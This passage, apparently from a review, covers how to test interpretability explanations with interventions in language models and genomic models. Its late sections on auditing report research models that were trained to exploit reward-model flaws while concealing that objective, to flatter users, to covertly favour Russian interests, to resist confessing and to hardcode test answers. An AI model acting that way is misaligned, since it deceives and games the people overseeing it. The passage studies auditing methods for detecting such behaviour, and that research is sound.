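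For their own test, Liu and Chen record the range that each neuron downstream of the patch covers in normal runs with the same answer. They then rerun the patched model with these neurons forced to stay within their ranges, and measure how much of the decision disappears. A score near zero means that the patch relied only on ordinary activity. When the planted pathway made individual neurons unusually active, the score was between 0.82 and 1.00. In a harder version, the pathway spread its effect over 128 neurons and kept each one within its normal range, so that only the combination was abnormal. The score then fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity with normal ones helped in most cases, but not on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, where the score was 0.48.

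The harder version also shows a gap in the validity condition. Madsen and colleagues count an edit to a concept in their model as valid if it stays within the range of values observed for that concept. Applied to single units, the same kind of check can miss a state in which each unit's value is within its observed range but the combination has never occurred.

It is less clear how often this matters in unmodified models. DAS readily found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways when individual neurons revealed them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusually active neurons. The first suspicious cases came from unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, after Liu and Chen had prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the real signal. About 30% of successes on a subject–verb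 agreement task then depended on abnormal activity. These figures can't settle the dispute between Makelov and Wu, because the check is poor at detecting abnormal combinations. They do suggest that ordinary patching is safer than a search that continues until something works.

### Testing an attribution graph

An attribution graph needs this kind of test more than most explanations do, because it traces a replacement model rather than the original. If the graph shows that a "France" feature adds 0.3 to the logit of "Paris", a researcher can set that feature to zero and check whether the logit falls by about 0.3 and whether downstream features weaken as the graph predicts. *Circuit Tracing* presents validation tools alongside its graphs for an 18-layer model, and *circuit-tracer* lets users set features to any value and observe the output.

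*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* presents a pipeline that groups and labels the features of an attribution graph. It reports that the pipeline has so far been validated only by Neuronpedia's graph scores and by stability across prompts, with interventions still planned. Neither check can show that the language model would respond as the graph predicts. For example, a group of features can appear reliably on similar prompts because the replacement model makes the same mistake on all of them.

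The strength of the intervention also matters. Grant and colleagues point out that some patching experiments, including published work on attribution graphs, multiply feature values by up to 15. In the example, multiplying the "France" feature by 15 should add $14\times0.3=4.2$ to the logit if the effect grows in proportion. A large shift towards "Paris" would show that the feature can steer the model, but it would be weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because the feature might never be that active on a real prompt. Removing the feature, or swapping in its value from another prompt, is a closer test of what the graph describes. If only the large multiplication shifts the output, the graph has probably identified a feature that can steer the model but that the model does not normally use.

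The success rate of these tests also needs a baseline. Suppose 40 of 50 interventions, or 80%, move the output in the predicted direction. Interventions on randomly chosen features would get the direction right about half the time. The correction used for motif recovery reduces 80% to $(0.8-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.6$. A stricter test would count only interventions where the size of the change also falls within a stated tolerance. It would also match each random feature to an attributed feature with similar activity, because very active features move the output more regardless of what they represent.

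### Features labelled by correlation

The same question arises for SAE features in genomic language models. Biologists can label these features by checking whether they are active at known binding sites, genes or repeats. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* uses this approach and reports 26 matches with an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines the share of known sites where the feature is active with the share of its activations that fall on those sites. A good match shows that the feature tracks the annotation, but the model might still not use the feature.

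*Hidden State Genomics*, a 2026 preprint, compares evidence from correlation and intervention in Nucleotide Transformer v2, a DNA language model with 500 million parameters. The researchers trained SAEs on all 24 layers and labelled features by their correlation with reference tracks of regulatory activity. The labels were inconsistent across layers, and the researchers judged them insufficient to support causal claims. They then built a graph linking DNA sequences to the features active on them, and used it to look for features that distinguish sequences that bind cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug, from those that don't. They tested these candidate features by changing them through the SAE's decoder and measuring the effect on a classifier that predicts binding.

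Changing the features that suppress the binding prediction could make the signal collapse, while changing the features associated with binding shifted the prediction gradually, depending on how many other binding-related signals were present. Someone who changed only one binding-associated feature might therefore have seen little effect and dismissed the feature. The researchers conclude, within the limits of the interventions they tried, that the model encodes fine details of sequence and conservation better than the distributed logic of gene regulation. They measured effects only on a separate classifier's predictions for one drug, so a feature that had no effect there could still matter for another task.

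Other groups have begun to pair SAEs with interventions from the start. In *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features*, Ali (2026) argues that the field has no principled way to tell a real concept inside a genomic model from an artefact of sequence composition. Ali combines sparse dictionaries with causal tests on two models with different architectures, one of them Nucleotide Transformer.

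A correlation can be enough when the claim is not about mechanism. *Decode-gLM* matched SAE features from Nucleotide Transformer to more than 100 kinds of annotation and found a feature that responded to an enhancer from cytomegalovirus, even though the training data was supposed to exclude viral genomes. The researchers traced the signal to contaminated reference databases. They didn't need an intervention to reach that conclusion, because it was about what the model had learned from, and the feature could have been evidence of that even if the model never used it for a prediction.

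## Predicting interventions that the explanation was not built from

An intervention confirms an attribution only for the kind of change the researcher made. If she found a circuit by swapping "Colosseum" for "Louvre", more landmark swaps will probably confirm it, because her search selected components that respond to them. A harder check is to use the explanation to predict the effects of changes that played no part in finding it, and then make those changes. Genomicists can do this with perturbation data, which come from experiments where researchers deliberately altered DNA or silenced a gene.

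### What the laboratory experiments measure

A massively parallel reporter assay (MPRA) measures how strongly thousands of short DNA sequences drive gene activity. Researchers place each sequence next to a reporter gene, with a barcode that identifies it, and put this DNA into cells. A sequence's activity is the amount of RNA carrying its barcode divided by the amount of DNA carrying it. The sequences can be natural or designed. They either stay outside the cell's chromosomes or a virus inserts them.

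Saturation mutagenesis measures the effect of every single-base change in one sequence, which takes 600 variants for 200 bases. It is the laboratory counterpart of *in silico* mutagenesis, so a biologist can compare the measured and predicted effects of each change. But Nagai and colleagues point out that it mainly reveals additive effects and provides little information about how motifs combine. If a site has two copies of a motif and either one is enough, the experiment would therefore agree with the misleading zero scores that *in silico* mutagenesis gives to both.

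CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) represses a chosen stretch of DNA in a living cell without cutting it, using a short RNA to guide a disabled form of the Cas9 protein to that stretch. Researchers can use it to test whether a gene needs a particular enhancer in its natural surroundings, which an MPRA can't test because it removes the sequence from those surroundings. They can also use CRISPRi to silence a gene and measure which other genes respond.

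Nagai and colleagues note that dense sets of perturbations like these are feasible only at single sites or small groups of sites, while techniques such as ATAC-seq cover the whole genome but measure most of it only once. An attribution that predicts the results well at one much-studied enhancer may therefore do worse at others.

### Why a prediction can fail

A failed prediction doesn't always count against the explanation, because something else may have changed between the data used to build the explanation and the experiment. Nagai and colleagues distinguish three such changes. The last column of the table extends their scheme to language models.

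| Shift | What changes | In genomics | In a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | The inputs, while the rule linking input to outcome stays the same | A model trained on the reference genome predicts the effect of rearranged motifs | A researcher tests a circuit found with one template on paraphrases |
| Label | How people measure the outcome | A model trained on accessibility predicts MPRA results | A researcher tests an explanation of a logit on sampled answers |
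| Concept | The rule itself | A model trained on one cell type predicts another | A researcher applies an explanation of a base model to its chat version |

(Elsewhere in machine learning, "label shift" usually means a change in how common each label is.)

Suppose that, according to an attribution, a GATA1 motif opens the chromatin at a site in K562 cells, but the same DNA has no effect in an MPRA. The attribution may be wrong, the site may need neighbouring DNA that the short test sequence left out, or the motif may open chromatin without making the reporter gene more active. A biologist who ran the MPRA in GM12878 cells, which make no GATA proteins, should have expected no effect. It helps to decide before the experiment which results would count against the attribution.

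### Attention scores and silenced genes

Kendiukhov (2026) used CRISPRi data to test a common way of interpreting two models, scGPT and Geneformer. The single-author preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability*, reports 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests. Both models are transformers trained on gene expression in individual cells. Geneformer's input for each cell is a list of its genes, ranked by expression. Each gene is a token, so attention assigns a number to each pair of genes, and biologists have taken high numbers as a sign that one gene regulates the other.

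Geneformer's attention does contain biological information. It is higher between gene pairs whose proteins interact in the early layers, and between pairs listed in TRRUST, a database of known regulatory relationships, in the later layers. Kendiukhov also found that attention scores can recover up to 1.85 times as much of TRRUST when computed separately within groups of similar cells. Someone who checked attention only against such a database would have found support for interpreting it as gene regulation.

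The harder test used an experiment in which researchers silenced genes one at a time in K562 cells. For each of 280 silenced genes, Kendiukhov used the attention between that gene and every other gene to predict which genes' expression would change. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen affected gene ranks above a randomly chosen unaffected one, so guessing scores 0.5. He then repeated the analysis on RPE1 cells, which come from the retina.

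| Predictor | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between the two genes' expression | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the responding gene's expression | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three single-gene statistics combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention to those three | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

The three statistics are a gene's average expression, its variance and the share of cells in which the experiment failed to detect it. Each scored 0.81–0.88 in K562, on a partly different set of 151 silenced genes. None depends on which gene the researchers silenced, so each ranks the other genes in the same order every time. They do well because some genes respond to many disturbances. Adding attention to these statistics did not help, even with 559,720 gene pairs to learn from or when the test used genes left out of training.

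In K562, attention did no better than simple correlation, while in RPE1 it was clearly better. It did worse (0.55 against 0.65) in a third dataset, which used CRISPRa, a technique that activates genes instead of silencing them. Kendiukhov argues that attention did better in RPE1 because it is a better stand-in there for the single-gene statistics. To test this, he compared affected genes with unaffected ones that had similar statistics, and attention's lead nearly vanished (0.568 against 0.561). The preprint also reports that attention beat correlation by 0.060 in K562, with a confidence interval that excludes zero, which is hard to reconcile with the K562 scores of 0.704 and 0.703 for the two methods.

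Kendiukhov then ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads (18 in each of 18 layers) by how well their attention recovered the pairs in TRRUST, and ablated some of them. Removing the 10 best "regulatory" heads left the AUROC at 0.704, and removing the best 50 lowered it to 0.701, which was not statistically significant. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but significant drop. Kendiukhov concludes that the regulatory heads matter less than random ones.

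The order of the layers may explain part of this. The baseline score of 0.704 comes from the attention in layer 13. If Kendiukhov also scored the ablated models from layer 13, changes to later layers could not have affected the result. That would explain why the score stayed at exactly 0.704 when he removed every head in layer 14, and again when he removed the MLP blocks of layers 13 to 15, which act after layer 13's attention. Heads that recover TRRUST pairs also tend to be in later layers, whereas a random sample includes early heads that feed layer 13. Kendiukhov confirmed that his ablations changed the model's activations and outputs, but that could happen without changing layer 13's attention. The comparison with single-gene statistics does not have this problem and is the stronger evidence.

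Kendiukhov also acknowledges that he has no positive control showing that his tests could detect true regulatory relationships if attention contained them. He limits his conclusion to the components he examined, since a model may predict well even if its attention is a poor guide to regulation.

The whole models do not always beat simple baselines either. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders reported in 2025 that five foundation models and two other deep-learning models all failed to beat deliberately simple methods at predicting how gene expression changes after researchers perturb one or two genes. For pairs of genes, one of the simple methods adds up the effects of the two single perturbations. Defenders of the deep models blame the usual metrics, because most genes barely change and a prediction of the average response already scores well. That is a reason to choose better metrics, but results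 on a new metric still need to be compared with the same simple baselines.

### When a language model will answer correctly

People who rely on a language model often want to know how it will behave on prompts nobody has tried. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) notes that this matters most where labelled test data are scarce, and that failures on such prompts are still hard to detect with current interpretability methods.

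In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a mechanism found on ordinary prompts can predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct will answer unusual ones correctly. One of their five tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The proposed mechanism is that the model checks the price against each bound, then combines the two results. They used distributed alignment search to find where the model stores the results of those checks.

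To predict whether the model answers a new prompt correctly, they copy these intermediate results from its run on that prompt into its runs on several old prompts that it answered correctly. If the outputs change as the mechanism implies, the model is probably using the mechanism on the new prompt, so they predict that its answer is right. They compared this method, which they call counterfactual simulation, with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the last token of the prompt. Half of the answers in each test set were wrong, and 0.5 is again chance. The table shows four of the ten settings, with the best variant of the confidence score and of the simulation.

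| Task and change | Llama's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price between bounds, new currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
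| Following an instruction, reworded template | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings. Its lead was large for the first two tasks, whose mechanisms are well understood, and small for the other two, whose mechanisms are only partly known. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, confidence did slightly better (0.81 against 0.79). Counterfactual simulation also has to run the model on the new prompt, so it predicts whether an answer is right, not what the answer will be.

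Huang and colleagues also checked whether the places where interventions work best give the best predictions. In general they did, but some early-layer representations had strong effects when swapped and were still poor predictors, probably because the model computes them whether or not its final answer is right.

### A useful sign that isn't the mechanism

Predictions can also succeed when the explanation behind them is wrong about cause and effect. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A model could get every training example right by checking either that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match or that the parentheses nest properly. These rules disagree only on strings such as "())(", which has two of each but closes a parenthesis too early. Li and colleagues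 kept these strings out of training and used them to find out which rule each model had learned.

Li and colleagues then looked for a sign of the nesting rule in the models' attention on ordinary strings. They called a head "hierarchical" if its attention distinguished positions where too many parentheses had already closed from other positions on at least 80% of the relevant strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on the unseen strings, and 68% of the models that followed the rule had such a head. Two-layer models leaned towards nesting anyway, but they report that using attention improves the predictions over using the training settings alone. For 79 models that turn English statements into questions, a similar sign had lower precision (76%) but higher recall (85%).

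Li and colleagues tested whether the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. In models with one type of hierarchical head, accuracy on the unseen strings fell, as expected. In models with the other, far more common type, accuracy rose, so the heads had been interfering with the rule that they predicted. The same ablation lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and unseen strings were weakly correlated (0.24).

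Li and colleagues argue that predicting behaviour is a worthwhile aim even without an explanation, just as geneticists use inherited traits that occur together without knowing why. That is reasonable if the goal is to anticipate failures. But a correct prediction doesn't prove a claim about mechanism, and the approach requires many trained models to compare. Someone with a single large model can't tell how often a given attention pattern occurs with a given rule.

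### Predicting failures on olympiad problems

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that applies the same idea to much larger models. Entrants receive a mathematics problem, a model that solves it and a kind of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still be right after the change. The organisers write each solution as a short program so they can alter the problem and compute the new answer. They label the model as not robust if it gets most of the altered versions wrong, and leave out unclear cases.

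The competition's organizers planned to use 150 problems for training and 30 hidden ones for testing, with at least eight models, which gives about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. Before the competition, they tried two baselines on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe on the last token of the problem was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69% of the time. With 240 independent cases, a submission that guessed would usually score between 44% and 56%. The real range is wider because all eight models face the same 30 problems.

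The organisers planned to publish the final results on 1 December 2026. Entrants may use weights and activations, but also output probabilities and other statistics that don't require access to model internals. A high score will therefore be evidence for interpretability only if it is higher than the best score achieved without using the internals.

### What a transcript already reveals

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on everyday prompts in *Would this change your answer?*. They had a language model look for odd behaviour in other models and run 5 to 15 experiments to explain each case. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave the output range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11 in 26 of 30 responses. When their pipeline renamed the function's parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

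Another language model then had to predict the results of such edits. In one condition it saw only the transcript and the proposed edit. In the others it could also call a tool that reads the target model's activations, up to five times. One tool answers questions about activations, one describes them in words, and one is a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models or for any of the three families of predictor model.

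The predictor used the tools, which sometimes helped but misled it about as often. Their output mostly repeated what the transcript already showed. For edits that changed the behaviour, a cause appeared explicitly in one tool's output in only 0.6% of cases. The study excluded activation patching, because a predictor that could intervene would be running the experiment instead of predicting its result. The study also covers mostly simple behaviour, where a careful reader of the transcript can often guess the cause.

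### How to run the test

Before making any of the held-out changes, a researcher should write down which component the explanation names, which way she predicts each change will move the output, and how large a movement counts. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing a behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by at most 15. They dropped the cases in between. A researcher who does the same should report how many cases she dropped.

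She should also hold out whole types of intervention. Kendiukhov chose layer 13 using separate data from brain tissue before looking at the K562 results. In a further analysis, he chose the layer by cross-validation on the K562 data, testing each choice on silenced genes that he had not used to make it. This led to layer 15, where attention beat correlation by a small but significant margin. With CRISPRa, which activates genes instead of silencing them, the result reversed. Holding out genes could not have revealed this, because every gene in the cross-validation had been silenced in the same way.

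The same can happen with a language model. Suppose a researcher finds a circuit by swapping landmarks, then uses it to predict whether each of 200 new edits will change the model's answer. For comparison, a colleague makes the same predictions using only the prompt and the model's original answer.

| Type of edit | Number | Correct with the circuit | Correct without internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another landmark | 150 | 96% | 82% |
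| Second landmark added as a distraction | 25 | 52% | 64% |
| Prompt translated | 25 | 52% | 72% |
| All edits | 200 | 85% | 78.5% |

The circuit helps her colleague only on the type of edit she used to find it. Her colleague does better without it on the other two types, but the gain on the first type is large enough that the circuit seems to help over all edits.

The best baselines depend on the claim. For gene models, they include single-gene statistics, and for language models, the model's own confidence and predictions by a reader of the transcript. Always predicting the most common outcome is also a useful baseline, because many edits change nothing. If the researcher revises her explanation after seeing where it failed, she needs new interventions to test the revised version.

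### Where to find the ground truth

Researchers disagree about whether biology or language models are better for testing explanations in this way. Those who favor biology argue that an experiment can refute an explanation with evidence from outside the model. In Kendiukhov's study, which illustrates this argument, the people who trained Geneformer or interpreted its attention had no influence over which genes responded when a laboratory silenced another gene.

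Researchers can intervene on a language model exactly, repeatedly and at little cost. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can run the target model can find out what a prompt edit does, and a complete investigation cost them about one or two dollars. Laboratory results in genomics are also harder to interpret than they look. When researchers silence a gene, some other genes respond only indirectly, so the genes that change are not all ones that it directly regulates.

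The two kinds of test also check different claims. If Geneformer has learned something false about cells, even an accurate explanation of how it works will not match CRISPRi data.

Even in a language model, knowing exactly how an edit changes the output doesn't establish which components were responsible. Renaming the parameters shows that their names caused Gemma's error, but not where in the network this happened. In the parenthesis experiment, Li and colleagues had full access to every model and correct predictions for most of them, but only ablation revealed that the most common hierarchical heads were working against the rule. Ablation can also give misleading results, so the strongest test of a claim about components uses a model whose mechanism the researcher already knows.

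## Testing the method on models whose mechanism is known

In an ordinary model, an intervention can show that an explanation is wrong, but nobody knows the right one. A researcher can test how far to trust a method by planting an answer and checking whether the method recovers it. If she plants a rule in the training data, she knows how the data arose, but the network may learn something else. If she builds or trains the network to follow a given procedure, she knows much more about what it computes.

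If a method can't recover a mechanism the network is known to have, nobody should use it to look for that kind of mechanism elsewhere. Success is weaker evidence that the method works, because planted mechanisms may be cleaner, stronger or more localised than those that arise in ordinary training.

### Motifs planted in DNA

In a simple genomic test, the researcher plants a motif in half of a set of random DNA sequences, trains a network to tell the two halves apart, and counts how many of the planted letters each attribution method ranks highest. Majdandzic and colleagues used artificial sequences with planted motifs to measure the benefit of their gradient correction.

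The simplest versions of this test make the methods look better than they are. The motif is the only nonrandom part of the sequence, so almost anything the network learns will involve it. If each positive sequence contains exactly one copy, no sequence has two motifs that are each enough for a positive prediction, so the misleading zeros that mutagenesis gives to redundant motifs never appear.

In 2022, Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje tested attribution methods on simulated sequences based on real accessibility experiments. A method based on Grad-CAM, which weights the patterns that a convolutional layer detects by their effect on the output, did badly on these sequences, although it had done well on a simpler simulation. Integrated gradients sometimes did worse than gradient times input. Someone who chose a method using the simpler benchmark could therefore have picked one that does badly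 on more realistic DNA.

### A gene network with known connections

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, planted a whole regulatory network. They simulated cells with 128 genes and disturbed each gene in turn. A matrix $A$ holds the effect of each gene on the others. If $\gamma$ is the disturbance, expression $x$ changes on average at the rate $Ax+\gamma$ and settles where that rate is zero. The direct effects and the settled changes are

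$$d=A\gamma,\qquad t=-A^{-1}\gamma .$$

Suppose gene 1 activates gene 2 and gene 2 activates gene 3, each with strength 0.5, while every gene's expression decays at rate 1. Raising gene 1 by one unit has a direct effect of 0.5 on gene 2 and none on gene 3, but once the cell has settled, gene 2 has risen by 0.5 and gene 3 has risen by 0.25 through gene 2.

The researchers trained scGPT on the undisturbed cells, then combined it with a second network, STATE, to predict the effects of the disturbances. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. As a null model, they rewired the true network 999 times, keeping the same number of incoming and outgoing connections for each gene.

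Attributing the predictions to the input that names the disturbed gene gave scores that matched the true network about as well as the model's own predicted changes did. These scores therefore added little to the output, although early in training they beat untrained models before the predicted changes did. Attributing the predictions to the disturbed gene's expression in undisturbed cells gave scores that found direct targets modestly but significantly better than the null. These scores did not recover whether the targets rose or fell.

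Nobody knows a real cell's whole network, so the researchers also simulated an analyst who knows only which of the six most-changed genes are direct targets. By that standard, every set of scores clearly beat random genes and the targets of other disturbances, but none did significantly better on the true network than on the rewired ones. The scores picked out genes that change a lot but did not distinguish the direct targets among them. An analyst who used only the two weaker nulls could have reported a discovery.

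The researchers planted the network in the data, so these results don't cleanly test the attribution method. Changes measured directly in the simulated cells matched the true network much better than anything derived from the model did. The model's overall error (0.855) was also larger than that of a baseline that always predicts the average disturbed cell (0.606). The attributions may have accurately described a model that had only partly learned the network.

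### Networks that follow a given algorithm

Researchers can be sure of a network's mechanism if they plant it themselves. Tracr, a compiler released by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its users know what every component does. But compiled weights look little like trained ones. As a compromise, InterpBench (2024) provides small transformers that were trained while chosen components were forced to carry out the steps of a known algorithm.

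Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, trained a network of this kind to complete sentences about two people with the right name. Since they knew its circuit, they could score a method by the AUROC with which it ranked the circuit's connections above the others. They ran the same methods on ordinary models, where they could check only how much of the behaviour a proposed circuit reproduces. If $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer and the alternative, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

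$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component's activation replaced by its value from another prompt. If the full model has a difference of 4, the emptied one −2 and the circuit 2.5, then $f$ is $4.5/6=0.75$. The benchmark measures the distance between $f$ and 1 across circuits from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so 0 is best.

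| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gradient estimate of patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, with average activations as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
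| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Patching each connection in turn did best on GPT-2 but worse than random on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it isn't always best because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because testing each connection alone may not predict the effect of removing many together. Information flow routes, which compares vectors without intervening, came close to the gradient estimate on the planted circuit but was barely better than random on Qwen-2.5.

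The planted circuit was therefore a poor guide to how methods ranked on ordinary models, although integrated gradients did well on both. However, the comparison used only one planted circuit, and a random ranking scored 0.44 on it instead of the expected 0.5, which suggests the scores are noisy. The two measures also test for different things, because several circuits can reproduce a behaviour equally well, as Méloux and colleagues found with XOR, but only one matches the planted connections.

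A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find where a model stores an intermediate result, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best, and SAE features were no better than individual neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants later improved circuit-finding by combining methods and filtering out components with unstable effects, and improved on the second part by using nonlinear methods. Nonlinear methods have more freedom than DAS to build a path the model doesn't normally use, so their gains need the same checks as a learned direction.

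### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Planted behaviours are closer to the problems that worry developers. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in the reward models used to train it and to conceal that objective, then asked four teams to find it. The three teams that succeeded had the model's weights and training data, and their tools included sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only query the model, so we can't tell how much of the others' success came from seeing inside the model and how much came from reading its training data.

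In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the audit. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it (documents that describe it, or conversations that show it) with two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

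An agent that could only chat with the target model succeeded 35.5% of the time. In the best tools, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the agent, and none of these tools used the target's internals. Success rose to 58.0% when the target continued the openings of documents, 53.2% when it wrote the user's next message, and 51.6% when the tool wrote the start of the target's answer. Without the second AI model, the same three techniques did no better than chat.

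Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped only on the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these targets, the tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On targets with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One tool, which pushed activations towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%, because models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed the false leads.

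An audit can fail even when the tool works. One audited model cheats at programming by hardcoding the answers to test cases. Sparse autoencoders picked out features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditing agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the hardcoding.

### Does the tool do better than asking the model?

Sheshadri and colleagues' baseline had chat access to the model, but some tests of tools use weaker baselines. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, point out that a tool may seem useful only because nobody asked the model to explain itself. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each copy followed a decision tree that used one to four of the facts. They also trained some copies to explain their real rule, some to give a false one, and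 some to give no explanation.

An auditor saw ten of the model's decisions and the output of at most one tool, then predicted the model's other decisions. The table gives the percentage the auditor predicted correctly, with 90% confidence intervals of about ±2 points.

| What the auditor used | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
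| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Vote among decision trees (no AI auditor) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the model's explanations were truthful, they were the best source of information. Otherwise relevance patching, a gradient-based estimate of patching, helped most. The last row shows a stricter baseline, which has no access to the model's internals. It searches for decision trees that fit the ten examples and takes a vote among them. Relevance patching beat this baseline by only 0.2 points when the explanations were false, but the baseline uses the fact that the rule is a tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know. When the models gave no explanations, relevance patching was clearly better at identifying the facts that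 the rule uses, with an F1 score of 78%, against 68% for the vote and 62% for the auditor with ten decisions.

Zhong and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores was explained by whether the rule used a fact, after accounting for which fact it was and its value. This explained a further 56% of the variation for relevance patching, about 2% for the logit lens, which turns intermediate activations into words, and 2% or less for the SAE scores. The logit lens and SAE scores mostly showed that the model had read the facts, and gave little information about which ones decided the answer.

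They also prove that no tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by more than $\sqrt{I/2}$, where $I$ is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's answer beyond the examples and the explanation. If the examples and explanation already determine the answer, $I$ is zero and even a perfect tool can't help.

### How the planting affects the score

The same tool can succeed or fail on the same behaviour, depending on how researchers trained the model to show it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military context. They used seven training methods, tuned so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tested several tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions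 about another model's activations.

With the oracles, an AI investigator found the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly. The rate fell to 16.3% when a model of a different type learned the quirk by imitating the answers of one of those models, and to 10.8% when the researchers worked the quirk into the model's original preference training instead of adding it afterwards. The last method is closest to how a quirk might arise in practice, and it gave some of the lowest scores with most tools. Tools also generally did better when they could compare the model with a version without the quirk, which an auditor of a new model may not have.

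Planting can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that 80 of the Pando models averaged only 86% of the original Gemma's score on a conversation test. They retrained the models on the same rules with pairs of better and worse answers, which restored much of the lost ability. The logit lens improved most at recovering the rule in the models that regained the most ability. Among 19 of the submarine-style models, its success correlated at 0.76 with the model's score on a general knowledge test. The logit lens's poor result in *Pando* may therefore partly reflect damaged models. Wang and colleagues looked at nine tools on the Pando models and report this link only for the logit lens.

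Before rejecting a method because it failed on a planted behaviour, a researcher should check that the model still works normally apart from the behaviour. If it doesn't, Wang and colleagues suggest moving its weights part of the way back to the original model's:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{planted}},\qquad 0\le q\le1 .$$

A smaller $q$ repairs more of the damage but weakens the behaviour, so she has to measure both.

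### Behaviours that nobody planted

The most direct evidence on whether success carries over comes from the study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which three tools that had each helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours gave no help with everyday prompts. The change of task could explain some of the drop, since an auditor searches for an unknown quirk while the predictor in this study judged a specific edit.

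Karvonen and colleagues offer another explanation. Narrow training tends to leave a concept active where it doesn't belong. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, an auditor can read the concepts active at the start of its reply and flag any that don't appear in the conversation. The cause of natural behaviour, by contrast, is usually in the prompt. When Gemma misread a function because of its parameter names, the names were in the prompt, but the predictor did not connect them to the error.

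Developers of these tools often say the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues tested this claim on four published cases in which such a tool had suggested the cause of a natural behaviour. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the same cause from a description of the behaviour alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also concludes that current tools give auditing agents no clear gains, but it relies on Karvonen and colleagues' study, so it isn't independent evidence.

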